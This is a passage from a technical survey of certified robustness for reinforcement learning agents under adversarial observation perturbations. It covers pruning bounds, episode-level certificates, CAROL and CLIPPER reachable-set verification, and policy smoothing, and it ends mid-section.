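Evidence from reinforcement learning is thin. Zhang and colleagues mixed interval bounds with a backward pass of linear bounds because others had found pure interval bounds unstable in training. Oikarinen and colleagues tried both pure interval bounds and the tighter mixture with RADIAL. Under a 1/255 attack in RoadRunner, agents trained with interval bounds scored 44,445 and those trained with the mixture scored 34,160. In Freeway the mixture scored slightly higher, 34.0 against 33.4, and in Pong both got perfect scores. But when they trained SA-DQN with interval bounds in BankHeist, it scored zero even without an attack. Whether interval bounds are good enough therefore also depends on the training loss. These figures are scores, not certification rates, so they do not test the paradox directly.

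### Does pruning make a policy more robust?

Pruning means setting some of a trained network's weights to zero, usually to save memory and computation. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, prove a theorem about its effect on a certified bound. They consider policies that choose actions at random with probabilities set by a network, and they build on the inequality behind the state-adversarial regulariser. Their bound on the loss from the worst attack is

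$$\max_s \left\{ V(s) - \tilde V(s) \right\} \le \alpha\, c\, \tilde L\, \varepsilon$$

The constant α is the same as before. The constant *c* depends on the type of policy and is ¼ for a policy that chooses among discrete actions. *L̃* limits how fast the network's output can change. For a ReLU network, it is the product of one number per layer, each computed from the absolute values of that layer's weights. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase any of these numbers, so pruning cannot raise the bound.

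The proof is simple and correct, but it concerns the bound, not the true worst case. The two can move in opposite directions, as in a network with two neurons whose average action is relu(*s*) − relu(*s*). This is always 0, so an attacker who changes the observation cannot change the average action. Pruning the second neuron's output weight leaves relu(*s*). At *s* = 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can then lower the average action from 0.5 to 0.3. The true sensitivity has risen from 0 to 1, while *L̃* has fallen from 2 to about 1.41. The abstract's claim that "pruning never makes the policy less robust" therefore does not follow from the theorem.

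The example also shows that a smaller loss under attack does not imply a higher worst-case return. If the reward rises with the action, the pruned policy loses something under attack and still earns more than the unpruned one ever did. Pruning every weight would give a policy that no attack on its observations can change, but that policy would have learned nothing. Pedley and colleagues account for this in a second result, which adds the original policy's shortfall without an attack, the performance lost through pruning, and the remaining bound on the attack's effect. Pruning reduces only the last term, so the best amount of pruning balances that reduction against the performance lost.

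Pedley and colleagues say that the bound can be loose in practice, and simple arithmetic suggests that it will usually guarantee nothing useful. A 64-by-64 layer whose weights are all 1/8 or −1/8 can be arranged to preserve the length of every vector, so that it does not amplify perturbations. Such a layer still multiplies *L̃* by 8, and three of them multiply it by 512. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and nonnegative rewards, the bound guarantees a positive return when the actions are discrete only if *L̃* is below about 2.

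Pruning may still help in practice. On three simulated robots, Pedley and colleagues report robustness gains of up to 25 per cent while keeping at least 95 per cent of the original performance. They pruned the agents during training, and training can enlarge the remaining weights. The theorem covers only removing weights from a fixed network, so it does not explain these gains on its own.

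## From one decision to the return of a whole episode

An action certificate covers a single step, but an attacker can usually interfere at every step of an episode. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, certificates for single decisions can together certify the return. The procedure is to run one episode without an attack and check every decision in it. If the verifier certifies the first decision, the agent takes the same first action under attack and reaches the same second state. If the verifier certifies the decision in that state, the third state is also the same, and so on to the end. The attacked episode therefore has the same return as the undisturbed one. Wu and colleagues express this with a certified radius for each step, below which no perturbation can change the action. The return stays the same for every ε below the smallest radius in the episode.

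This certificate is exactly tight and takes only one check per step, but it covers only one starting position. For example, Zhang and colleagues certified every decision of a Pong agent in 50 test episodes, so the agent is certain to score 21 from those starts as long as the game always responds the same way to the same actions. If the game were random, the verifier would have to certify the decision in every state that could result.

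### What one uncertified decision does

Suppose a cart-pole agent keeps the pole up for all 200 steps, and the verifier certifies every decision except the 61st. The agent is sure to earn its first 60 points, and since no reward is negative, 60 is a sound lower bound on its return. To find a better bound, the verifier has to follow both possible pushes at step 61. The certificates for steps 62 to 200 apply only to the states of the original episode, so the verifier has to check every decision again on the new branch. If it fails to certify one of them, the branch splits again.

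If an episode can meet at most *n* uncertified states, and the attacker can force up to *m* different actions in each, the number of episodes to follow can reach

$$m^n$$

The appendix to the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues gives this count as *n*ᵐ, which swaps the base and the exponent. Twenty uncertified states with two possible actions each give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible episodes, while the printed formula gives 400. If a tighter bound on the network certifies the action in ten of the twenty states, at most 1,024 possible episodes remain.

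### Searching the possible episodes

To search these episodes, a program needs to know which actions an attacker can force in each state. Oikarinen and colleagues get this from bounds on the network. For each action *i*, the verifier computes a lowest score and a highest score over all permitted observations. The set of possible actions is

$$\Gamma(s) = \Big\{\, i : \overline{Q}_i \ge \max_j \underline{Q}_j \,\Big\}$$

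An action outside this set always scores lower than some other action, so the agent never takes it. The set may still include actions that no attacker can force, because the bounds are loose.

Absolute Worst-Case Reward follows every action in Γ from every state it reaches and reports the lowest total reward. In a deterministic environment with discrete actions, this is a true lower bound on the return from the chosen start. The bound is loose only when Γ includes actions that an attacker cannot force. Without them, it would equal the exact worst-case return, because a per-step budget lets the attacker choose afresh at every step. The method needs a simulator that it can reset to an earlier state, and its drawback is the exponential number of episodes it must run.

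Greedy Worst-Case Reward follows only one episode. At each step it takes the action in Γ with the lowest score and adds the reward to a total, so its running time grows only linearly with the length of the episode. Oikarinen and colleagues call the result a good estimate of the return under the worst sequence of attacks. The estimate can be too high or too low, so it is not a bound.

The greedy method's estimate can be too high even when its scores are accurate, because the scores assume no further attack. Suppose the attacker can force either action in the first state. "Right" has a score of 8 and leads to a return of 8 whatever happens next. "Left" has a score of 10, which is the return if the agent receives correct observations from then on, but one more false observation would cut the return to 1. The greedy method chooses "right" for its lower score and reports 8, although the worst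 case is 1. The estimate is too low when the greedy method follows a harmful action that no attacker could force but that the loose bounds failed to exclude.

CROP's tree search, published by Wu and colleagues in 2021, is a full search like Absolute Worst-Case Reward, but it covers many attack strengths in one run. For each state it computes a series of radii. Below the first radius the agent always takes its best action, below the second it takes one of its best two, and so on. The search proceeds as follows:

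1. It starts with ε = 0 and follows the undisturbed episode.
2. In every state it visits, it puts the actions that are not yet possible into a queue, ordered by the ε at which each becomes possible.
3. When it has followed every possible episode for the current ε, it records the lowest return, raises ε to the next value in the queue and follows the new branches.

The set of possible episodes does not change between consecutive values of ε in the queue, so the certified return is a step function of ε that can drop only at those values.

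Wu and colleagues shorten the search in two ways. If no reward is negative, the search can abandon a branch as soon as its reward so far reaches the lowest total already found. The search also stores the states it has visited so that it doesn't explore them twice. For Pong, they also suggest that a program given the ball's speed could skip the steps during which the ball flies between the paddles. Even so, the number of states to explore can grow exponentially with the number of variables in the state.

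The search assumes a deterministic environment, discrete actions and a policy that averages its Q-values over noisy copies of each observation. The radii come from random samples, so each holds only with a stated confidence, and the chances of error add up over a tree with thousands of states.

In the game Freeway, agents trained with RADIAL had the highest certified returns, followed by the two versions of SA-DQN. In Pong, the search gave useful certificates only for weak noise and small perturbations. Wu and colleagues found that some agents had the same return under attack but very different certificates. This mismatch could come from weak attacks or loose bounds.

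### Learning the worst case

Following every episode separately wastes work when many of them pass through the same states. WocaR-RL, the 2022 defence mentioned earlier, instead learns a worst-case value for each state and action. The value satisfies

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{a' \in \Gamma(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big]$$

In words, the agent takes action *a* now, and at every later step the attacker makes it take the worst action possible. Because the update takes an expectation over the next state, the method also works in random environments. For a problem with few states, repeating this update would give a sound bound on the worst-case return. It would also avoid the exponential count, because each round handles every state only once.

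WocaR-RL trains a neural network to approximate this value and uses it to steer the agent away from states where an attack would greatly reduce its return. The network can be wrong by an unknown amount, so its output is an estimate, not a certificate. The collapse of WocaR-RL agents in the large attack search of September 2026 shows that the lack of a certificate matters in practice.

| Method | Episodes it follows | Main assumptions | Result |
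|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Worst-Case Reward | All that the bounds cannot exclude | Deterministic environment, discrete actions, resettable simulator | Lower bound from one start |
| Greedy Worst-Case Reward | One | Discrete actions | Estimate, too high or too low |
| CROP tree search | All within the certified radii, for rising ε | As for the first method, and a policy that averages over noise | Lower bound from one start, with a confidence level |
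| WocaR-RL | None to the end; it learns from single steps | An accurate learned value | Estimate |

### Reachable sets and the return

A tree search cannot handle continuous actions, because an attacker who shifts the observation can cause infinitely many different torques. The alternative is to follow all possible episodes together, as one set of states. The reachable set at step *t* contains every state that the agent and its environment can be in at that step. A verifier computes a set X̂ₜ that contains it:

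1. It starts with the set of possible starting states.
2. It enlarges this set by ε in every direction, to include every observation the attacker may show.
3. It bounds the policy network over these observations, which gives a set Âₜ of possible actions.
4. It bounds the next state over all the possible states and actions.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the end of the episode.

In a deterministic environment, every episode that an attacker can cause stays inside these sets. The lowest rewards in them therefore add up to a certificate:

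$$V_{\text{worst}} \ge \sum_t \gamma^t \min_{s \in \hat X_t,\; a \in \hat A_t} r(s,a)$$

The sum can be loose even if every set is exact. The lowest rewards at steps 5 and 6 may belong to different episodes, and there may be no single attack that can produce both. The larger problem is that the sets are not exact, and each step starts from the enlarged set that the previous step produced.

A system with one variable shows how quickly this gets out of hand. Let the state *x* start anywhere between −1 and 1, and let the controller push it back towards zero with *u* = −0.5*x*:

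$$x' = x + u = x - 0.5x$$

The true next state is 0.5*x*, so the set of states halves in width at every step, and after ten steps its radius is 0.001. If the verifier bounds the state and the control separately, its bound grows instead. When *x* lies between −*r* and *r*, the control lies between −0.5*r* and 0.5*r*, so the verifier bounds their sum between −1.5*r* and 1.5*r*. The radius it computes therefore grows by 50% at every step.

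| Step | True radius | Radius with separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 |

If the reward at each step is −|*x*|, the worst return over the first ten states is −2.0, but the separate bounds certify only −113.3. There is no attack on this system, and the bound on the controller alone is exact at every step. The error comes from combinations that the separate bounds allow, such as *x* = 1 with *u* = 0.5, in which the controller pushes the wrong way.

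Adding an attacker changes the true set very little. If the attacker can shift each observation by 0.1, the true radius settles near 0.1 because the controller keeps correcting most of the resulting error, but the separate bounds reach 63.3 after ten steps.

Splitting the starting set into small pieces helps, but it requires many pieces. In the version without an attacker, each piece still grows 57.7-fold in ten steps. To keep every piece within 0.1 of its centre, the verifier would need 577 pieces. Four independent variables of this kind would need 577⁴ pieces, or about 110 billion.

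A better remedy is to use linear bounds, which keep the control as a function of the state until the two are added. If the bounds place *u* between −0.5*x* − *e* and −0.5*x* + *e* for some small error *e*, the next state lies within *e* of 0.5*x*, and the radius becomes 0.5*r* + *e* rather than 1.5*r* + *e*.

### The wrapping effect

Even with exact bounds on the next state, the verifier's set of possible states can grow because of the shape used to store it. The simplest shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes, which needs only a lowest and a highest value for each variable. Suppose the set is a square in two variables and each step rotates it by 45 degrees. The rotated square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. At the next step, the verifier rotates this whole box, including the corners that no real state occupies, and encloses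 it in an even larger box.

After eight steps the true square has rotated back to where it started. The box has grown by a factor of √2 eight times, which makes each side 16 times as long and the area 256 times as large. This growth is called the wrapping effect. It occurs in many real systems. For example, when a vehicle turns, the set of its possible positions also rotates.

A zonotope, a shape made by adding line segments to a central point, avoids the problem for rotations. The verifier stores the shape as a list of those segments, and rotating every segment rotates the shape exactly. But nonlinear steps add segments to the list, so the verifier has to simplify the shape from time to time, and every simplification enlarges it a little.

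### CAROL and its learned model of the environment

Computing reachable sets requires a formula for the next state, which a reinforcement learning agent usually lacks. CAROL (Yang et al., 2023) learns one by training a neural network to predict the average next state from the current state and action. The random part of the prediction does not depend on the state or action. At every step, CAROL enlarges the set of next states by a margin ε_E to account for the model's error.

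Because the environment may be random, CAROL draws a starting state and a series of random disturbances, then carries a box of states through the model and the policy with these disturbances fixed. The sum of the lowest rewards bounds the return for that draw. CAROL repeats this for many draws and averages the results. Its certificate therefore takes the worst case over the attacker's choices and averages over chance, as the definition of worst-case return requires.

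CAROL also uses this calculation in training. It subtracts the lowest possible reward from the ordinary reward and penalises the policy when the difference exceeds a threshold. Training uses interval bounds, while the final certificate uses the tighter CROWN bounds. Each training step takes about twice as long as usual. The penalty looks only one step ahead, so training does not directly encourage the policy to keep the boxes small over longer periods.

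Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. They trained against shifts of 0.05 or 0.075 in each observed number but computed the main certificates for shifts of 1/255, 13 to 19 times smaller. They explain that tight bounds over many steps are hard to get because errors accumulate.

With this smaller budget, CAROL had higher certified returns than MBPO, the training algorithm it builds on. For some MBPO agents the verifier gave no finite bound. CAROL also beat SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, the continuous-action versions of the two robust training methods from the previous section. For this comparison Yang and colleagues trained five separate models of each environment, so no agent had the advantage of a model trained alongside it. Even CAROL's certificates became poor within 10 steps on Ant and 20 steps on HalfCheetah. Full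 episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so a useful certificate covered at most about 2 per cent of an episode.

The table shows average returns over whole episodes, first without an attack and then with one. Yang and colleagues used the full training budget for the attack, a 2020 method that searches for the observation that changes the agent's action most.

| Robot and per-step limit | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | CAROL |
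|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,246 → 2,874 | 3,424 → 3,214 | 3,547 → 3,100 | 3,290 → 3,201 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 3,816 → 3,617 | 4,272 → 4,444 | 2,935 → 3,023 | 3,784 → 3,774 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.075 | 7,706 → 2,315 | 3,194 → 3,232 | 3,687 → 3,410 | 5,822 → 3,962 |
| Ant, 0.05 | 4,052 → 406 | 5,369 → 5,327 | 4,694 → 4,479 | 5,697 → 5,362 |

CAROL had the highest return under attack on HalfCheetah and Ant, came within 13 points of the best on Hopper, and was clearly behind SA-PPO on Walker2d. These returns are probably far above the worst case. Some agents scored slightly higher with the attack than without it, and learned attacks developed later did much more damage to agents of the same kind.

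The gap between the attacked and certified returns does not show how loose CAROL's bound is, because the two returns use different budgets and episode lengths. Yang and colleagues also compared some single runs from the same start over short periods. In these runs, the certified return was always below the return under attack, and the gap widened with every step. They give the two usual explanations for the gap, a weak attack and accumulating errors. They also take the lower certified return as a sign that the bound is sound, but this is weak evidence, because a bound that is slightly too high can still lie below the return under a weak attack.

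### What "probabilistically sound" leaves open

Yang and colleagues describe the certificates as probabilistically sound. Let R̂ be the average that CAROL computes from *N* draws over *T* steps, and let *q* be the probability that the model's error at one step exceeds the margin ε_E. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − *p*, the true worst-case return *R* satisfies

$$R \;\ge\; \hat R \;-\; \frac{1}{\sqrt p}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}}{N}} \;-\; \left(1-(1-q)^T\right) C$$

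Here Var is the variance of the bound from one draw to the next. The first correction allows for an unlucky sample. With 25 draws and 95 per cent confidence, it equals 0.89 standard deviations, and more draws reduce it.

The second correction, for errors in the model, is harder to reduce. Yang and colleagues chose the margin so that *q* = 0.1. Under the theorem, the model then has only a 35 per cent chance of staying within that margin throughout 10 steps, and a 12 per cent chance throughout 20. Otherwise, the loss can be as large as *C*. The certified returns they report are the averages R̂, with neither correction subtracted, so the theorem does not guarantee the reported values.

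*C* can be very large, depending on how much one step of the model can enlarge a difference between two states. If that factor is 2, *C* contains a term of 2ᵀ, which is more than a million for 20 steps. The proof uses *L*_E*L*_π as the factor, where *L*_E limits how fast the model's prediction changes with its inputs and *L*_π limits how fast the action changes with the observation. This seems to be a mistake, because it omits the current state's direct effect on the next one. If a policy always takes the same action, *L*_π is 0, and the formula implies that old errors disappear at every step. But if the next state is the current state plus the action, old errors remain and new ones add to them. A safe factor would be *L*_E(1 + *L*_π), which makes *C* even larger.

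The value of *q* is also uncertain. The theorem assumes that the limit on the model's error applies to every state and action. Yang and colleagues say that measuring the error everywhere is very difficult, so they measured it in states that random policies visited. A robot trained to run will reach states that those policies do not. An attacker may also steer the robot towards states where the model is least accurate, and then the chance of a large error is no longer 10 per cent per step.

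Yang and colleagues repeated the calculation as if the model were perfect to see how much the error margin matters. The certified returns rose, and Walker2d kept reasonable certificates for longer, but the general pattern stayed the same. The error margin therefore explains only part of the decline over time, and the rest must come from the growing boxes and the real effect of repeated attacks.

### Bounding the network and the physics together

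Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, deal with the case in which the equations of motion are known. Their verifier, CLIPPER, published in September 2026, treats all the steps of an episode as one long computation, as if the controller and the physics were layers of a single network. One step has the form

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + h\,\big(F(x_t) + B\,u(x_t) + e_t\big)$$

where *F* is the physics, *u* the controller network, *B* a matrix that says which variables the controls affect, *e*ₜ a disturbance and *h* the length of the step. Linear bounds for *F* and *u* are both functions of the same *xₜ*, so CLIPPER can add them before it computes the range. In the one-variable example this gives 0.5*x*, and the radius shrinks as it should.

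The physics also needs linear bounds. A vehicle's forward motion, for example, depends on its speed times the cosine of its heading. CLIPPER evaluates such a function on a grid of points and constructs one surface above it and one below. It then replaces each surface with a single flat one and adjusts the slopes to tighten the result, much as α-CROWN does for neurons.

By default, CLIPPER computes a new box after every step, which is fast but brings back the wrapping effect. If these boxes are too large to prove the property, CLIPPER carries the linear bounds back through several steps to the starting states, which preserves the connections between variables and between steps.

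If that also fails, CLIPPER uses branch and bound. It can split a neuron, as verifiers for single networks do, or divide the range of a state variable at any step of the episode. Each half then gets tighter bounds for the rest of the episode. In the benchmark tests below, CLIPPER's rule for choosing splits never selected a neuron. The controllers were small, and most of the looseness in the bounds came from the physics. In one task the controller had 500 neurons, but only 7 were unstable on the first pass, so tighter bounds on the network alone would have helped little in that task.

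### Results on the control benchmarks

The closest thing to a standard test for such methods is a set of problems from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verifying control systems. Its 2025 edition has 12 problems with neural network controllers, each requiring a proof that the system reaches a goal, avoids a set of unsafe states, or both. Akinwande and colleagues converted the problems from continuous to discrete time and ran six verifiers on one workstation. They had to modify one of the verifiers, CROWN-Reach, to handle discrete time. Their results are therefore separate from the competition's official ranking.

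CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems. CORA, which uses zonotopes, solved 8, immrax solved 7, and the other three solved 4 each. The required property is false in four of the problems, and for those "solved" means only that the verifier computed the reachable sets. The table shows how many seconds a proof took in the eight problems where the property is true.

| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
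|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | No proof |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Navigation, robustly trained controller | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof | No proof |
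| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No proof | No proof |

None of the six verifiers solved the last two problems, the quadrotor and docking. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, but the docking problem has only 4 and its physics is linear, so size is not the only obstacle. The docking spacecraft can start anywhere between 70 and 106 in both position coordinates, a much wider range than in most of the other problems, and its speed limit tightens as it approaches the target.

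The two navigation problems differ only in the controller. Adversarial training made the controller easier to verify, by a factor of 8 for CLIPPER and 36 for CORA. The comparison covers only one pair of controllers, but the result fits the evidence from single decisions that training can make a network easier to certify.

CORA's sets were usually tighter, with the smallest final set in six problems to CLIPPER's two. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to CLIPPER's boxes, which become looser when a vehicle turns (the wrapping effect). CLIPPER compensates by splitting more, which probably explains why it was slower than CORA on the unicycle and navigation problems. However, CORA failed on the attitude problem and a 12-variable aeroplane problem, both of which CLIPPER solved.

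Two more experiments measured how much computation tighter bounds require. In the first, Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER's flat surfaces with bounds that split each physical formula into simple parts. The second compared splitting at any step with splitting only the starting set, using 96 pieces in both cases.

| Test | Method | Seconds | Volume of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, step 15 | CLIPPER's flat surfaces | 12.4 | 4.07 × 10⁻⁶ |
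| | Simple parts, CROWN bounds | 88.0 | 1.21 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unicycle, final step | Splits at any step | 107.9 | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| | Splits at the start only | 86.1 | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control, final step | Splits at any step | 2,619 | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |
| | Splits at the start only | 2,272 | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |

The bounds from simple parts gave a volume less than a third as large but took seven times as long. Splitting at any step reduced the volume by 27 per cent in the unicycle problem and 40 per cent in the attitude problem, for 25 and 15 per cent more time. Volume exaggerates these gains because it multiplies the reductions in every variable, and the unicycle has four variables and the attitude problem six. The later splits shortened the average side of the box by only about 8 per cent. Whether that matters depends on how close the set is to the unsafe states.

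Akinwande and colleagues also tried a camera-based controller for emergency braking in front of a stopped obstacle. An image-generating network supplies the picture for each distance. An earlier study had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. Using CLIPPER and a simple argument about braking distances, Akinwande and colleagues proved 1,116 of these safe with 120 hours on a data-centre GPU, leaving 2,752 open. The proofs cover the images that the network can generate, which may differ from real camera images.

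### From safe sets to returns

CLIPPER proves that a system with known equations reaches its goal or avoids unsafe states, but it does not compute a return. For some rewards, such a proof also bounds the return. In cart-pole, which gives a reward of 1 per step, proving that the pole stays up for 120 steps guarantees a return of at least 120. A walking robot's reward depends on its speed and effort at every step, so a verifier would have to add up the lowest reward in each step's set of reachable states. A set small enough to exclude a fall may still allow a wide range of speeds, which would make the bound loose.

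The benchmark problems also contain no attacker who changes observations. The only disturbances act on the physics, and they are zero in most of the problems. CLIPPER's calculation could include a false observation as one more bounded input at every step, but this would widen the sets, and Akinwande and colleagues did not test it. CAROL includes the attacker and the reward but relies on a learned model with uncertain errors. CLIPPER's bounds are sound for the equations it is given, but only at the time steps themselves, so a vehicle that is safe at two successive steps could still touch an obstacle between them.

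## Certificates from random noise added to observations

Reachable sets require a model of the environment, and their bounds usually loosen with every step. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems. The agent adds random noise to every observation and plays thousands of episodes, and a theorem converts the returns from those episodes into a lower bound on its return under attack. The calculation also doesn't require the network's weights. A policy that acts on these noisy observations is called a smoothed policy.

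### Smoothing a single decision

Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the four numbers in a cart-pole agent's observation *o*. The network picks "right" for most of the noisy copies, a share *p*, and "left" for the rest. An attacker who shifts *o* by δ moves the centre of the distribution of noisy copies but does not change its shape. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions overlap heavily, so *p* cannot fall far.

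How far it falls depends on where the "left" observations are. In the worst arrangement, they all lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two distributions apart. Let Φ(*z*) be the probability that a standard normal number is below *z*, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. The boundary is then σΦ⁻¹(*p*) away from *o*, and after the shift the share for "right" is at least

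$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to an observation, and the agent then picks its majority action with probability *p*. If an attacker shifts the observation, the probability of that action stays above one half as long as the shift is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.2 and *p* = 0.95, no shift shorter than about 0.33 can change the majority action. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this result for image classifiers in 2019.

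To use the guarantee, the agent has to run its network on many noisy copies at every step and take a vote. Wu and colleagues average the Q-values over the copies instead. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the action cannot change within a radius of

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right)$$

The rescaling requires the network's highest and lowest possible Q-values, which are unknown. Wu and colleagues therefore estimate a range from a large set of states and clip any Q-value outside it. The best amount of noise depends on the task, because a larger σ makes the averages less sensitive to the observation but also brings the two highest averages closer together.

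### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the usual proof

If an attacker fixes every perturbation in advance, a whole episode can be treated as one decision. The noise from all the steps forms a single random vector, which the attack shifts by a fixed amount. The formula above then applies, with the norm of all the perturbations taken together replacing the norm of the single shift.

An adaptive attacker can shift the vector of observations by an amount that depends on the noise. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with an episode of two steps. The agent's first action may reveal to the attacker whether the noise pushed the first observation up or down. Suppose the attacker then shifts the second observation in the same direction. If we plot the second noisy observation against the first, half of the cloud of points has moved up and the other half down. The result is no longer a shifted Gaussian,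 so the formula for the overlap of two Gaussians does not apply.

### The policy-smoothing theorem

Kumar and colleagues proved in 2021 that the same formula holds anyway. In their method, policy smoothing, the agent draws one fresh noise vector at each step and acts on that single noisy observation, without a vote. Take any event in an episode, such as keeping the pole up for 120 steps, and let *p* be its probability with the noise but without an attack. Against every attacker with an episode-wide ℓ2 budget *B*, adaptive or not, the event still has a probability of at least

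$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

The proof turns an arbitrary attacker into a very simple one:

1. An attacker gains nothing by acting at random. Some outcome of the attacker's coin flips is at least as harmful as the average, so a deterministic attacker can follow that outcome every time.
2. At the last step, the earlier steps have already happened, so the attacker's perturbation is a fixed vector and the noise is an ordinary Gaussian. This noise is the same in every direction, so in the worst case only the length of the perturbation matters. The attacker may as well use all of the remaining budget and change only the first number in the observation.
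3. The last two perturbations can merge into one. Their squared lengths add up to whatever remained of *B*² before them, so a single perturbation at the earlier step can have the same total length and the same worst-case effect. Repeating this moves the whole budget to the first step.

The calculation does not depend on the environment, because the environment responds to a given noisy observation in the same way whether or not an attacker influenced it. The proof also allows agents with memory and non-Markov environments, but it relies on Gaussian noise and an ℓ2 budget, which make all perturbation directions equivalent and let squared perturbation lengths add up across time steps.

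The single large perturbation at the first step is the worst attack only in the worst environment that is consistent with *p*. Other attacks may do more harm to a particular agent. In cart-pole, for example, an agent can often recover from one bad observation while the pole is still upright.

Suppose σ = 0.2 and the agent succeeds in 95 per cent of noisy episodes. If the attacker's total ℓ2 budget for the episode is 0.2, the guaranteed success rate is 0.74. If the budget is 0.4, the rate is 0.36. An attacker with a per-step ℓ2 budget of only 0.05 can reach a total of 0.05 × √200 = 0.71 over 200 steps, which reduces the guaranteed rate to 0.03.

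### From probabilities to returns

In cart-pole, the return is the number of steps the pole stays up, so the expected return is the sum of the probabilities of surviving at least 1 step, at least 2, and so on up to 200. Kumar and colleagues apply the theorem to each probability and add the results. If the agent above either lasted all 200 steps or fell at once, its certificates for the three budgets would be 148, 72 and 6.

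The probabilities must be estimated from sampled episodes, and small sampling errors can matter a great deal because an attack can make a rare failure common. If an agent never fails in 10,000 episodes, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which subtracts the same margin from the estimate at every threshold, gives *p* ≥ 0.986 with 95 per cent confidence. The Clopper–Pearson method treats each threshold separately and gives *p* ≥ 0.9992, even after allowing for 200 thresholds. With σ = 0.2 and *B* = 0.4, the certified success rate is 0.58 using DKW and 0.87 using Clopper–Pearson. Kumar and colleagues used Clopper–Pearson in cart-pole, where it gave slightly better certificates for their agents.

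Extra episodes strengthen the Clopper–Pearson guarantee only slowly. It drops below one half at *B* = 3.1σ with 10,000 perfect episodes and at 4.3σ with a million.

### Results on four tasks

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on two simple control problems and two Atari games. In Mountain Car, one of the control problems, the agent chooses a continuous acceleration to get an underpowered car to its destination within 999 steps. The researchers shortened Pong to a single round of about 100 steps and Freeway to 250 steps. Agents in all four tasks act on several recent observations. The attacker can alter each observation only once, when it first arrives, and the altered version then stays in the agent's memory.

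To conserve its budget, the attack on undefended agents perturbs an observation only if doing so would reduce the Q-value by more than a set amount, and it stops as soon as the action changes. In cart-pole and Pong, this attack reduced the undefended agents' return below the smoothed agents' certified return. Kumar and colleagues do not claim the same for Freeway or Mountain Car.

The cart-pole comparison partly reflects a weak baseline. The undefended agent observed five time steps, or 20 numbers, and was much easier to attack than an agent that observed only the four numbers from the current step. Even compared with the four-number agent, the smoothed agent's certificate was higher when the perturbations were large.

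The method failed on a full game of Pong, which runs until one player scores 21 points. The certificate no longer exceeded the return of an undefended agent under attack.

### Two meanings of "tight"

Kumar and colleagues call their certificate tight because they can construct a one-step game that attains it. The first number in the agent's observation is only noise unless an attacker changes it. The agent takes the good action if this number is below σΦ⁻¹(*p*) and a bad action otherwise, so without an attack it succeeds with probability *p*. An attacker who adds *B* to the number lowers the probability to exactly the value in the theorem, so no better formula in terms of *p*, *B* and σ can hold for all agents.

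For a particular agent the certificate can still be very loose. Atari games are deterministic, so an agent could win by memorising a sequence of moves and ignoring the screen, and Kumar and colleagues had to make actions repeat at random to prevent this. False observations could not harm an agent that ignores the screen, so its worst-case return would equal its undisturbed return for every *B*, yet its certificate would fall towards zero as *B* grew. The theorem uses only the returns, so its bound must also hold for an agent that earns the same returns but depends heavily on what it observes.

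The wide gap between the certificates and the smoothed agents' returns under attack also suggests that the certificates are loose, but the attack had a clear weakness. It searched for a perturbation that changed the agent's preferred action on average over 128 noise samples, while the agent acts on a single sample, where the same perturbation may have no effect.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the failure in full Pong to the structure of the game. In the theorem's worst-case environment, one perturbation affects all later rewards, but the rounds of a Pong match are almost separate. To illustrate how much this matters, we can use a simple match of 21 independent rounds, each a copy of the one-step game above with *p* = 0.95 and σ = 0.2, where the attacker has *B* = 0.4 for the whole match.

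| Quantity | Expected wins out of 21 |
|---|---|
| No attack | 19.9 |
| True worst case, with the budget spread evenly | 18.6 |
| Certificate from the distribution of total wins, known exactly | 17.5 |
| The same certificate from 10,000 matches, with the DKW margin | about 10.6 |
| Certificate for each round separately, added up | 7.6 |

The last row is so low because it assumes the attacker can use the whole budget in every round. Using the total number of wins avoids most of that loss, and the sampling margin then lowers the bound more than the theorem does. Kumar and colleagues used the DKW margin for full Pong, so sampling may explain part of the failure there too.

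### CROP's bounds on the whole episode

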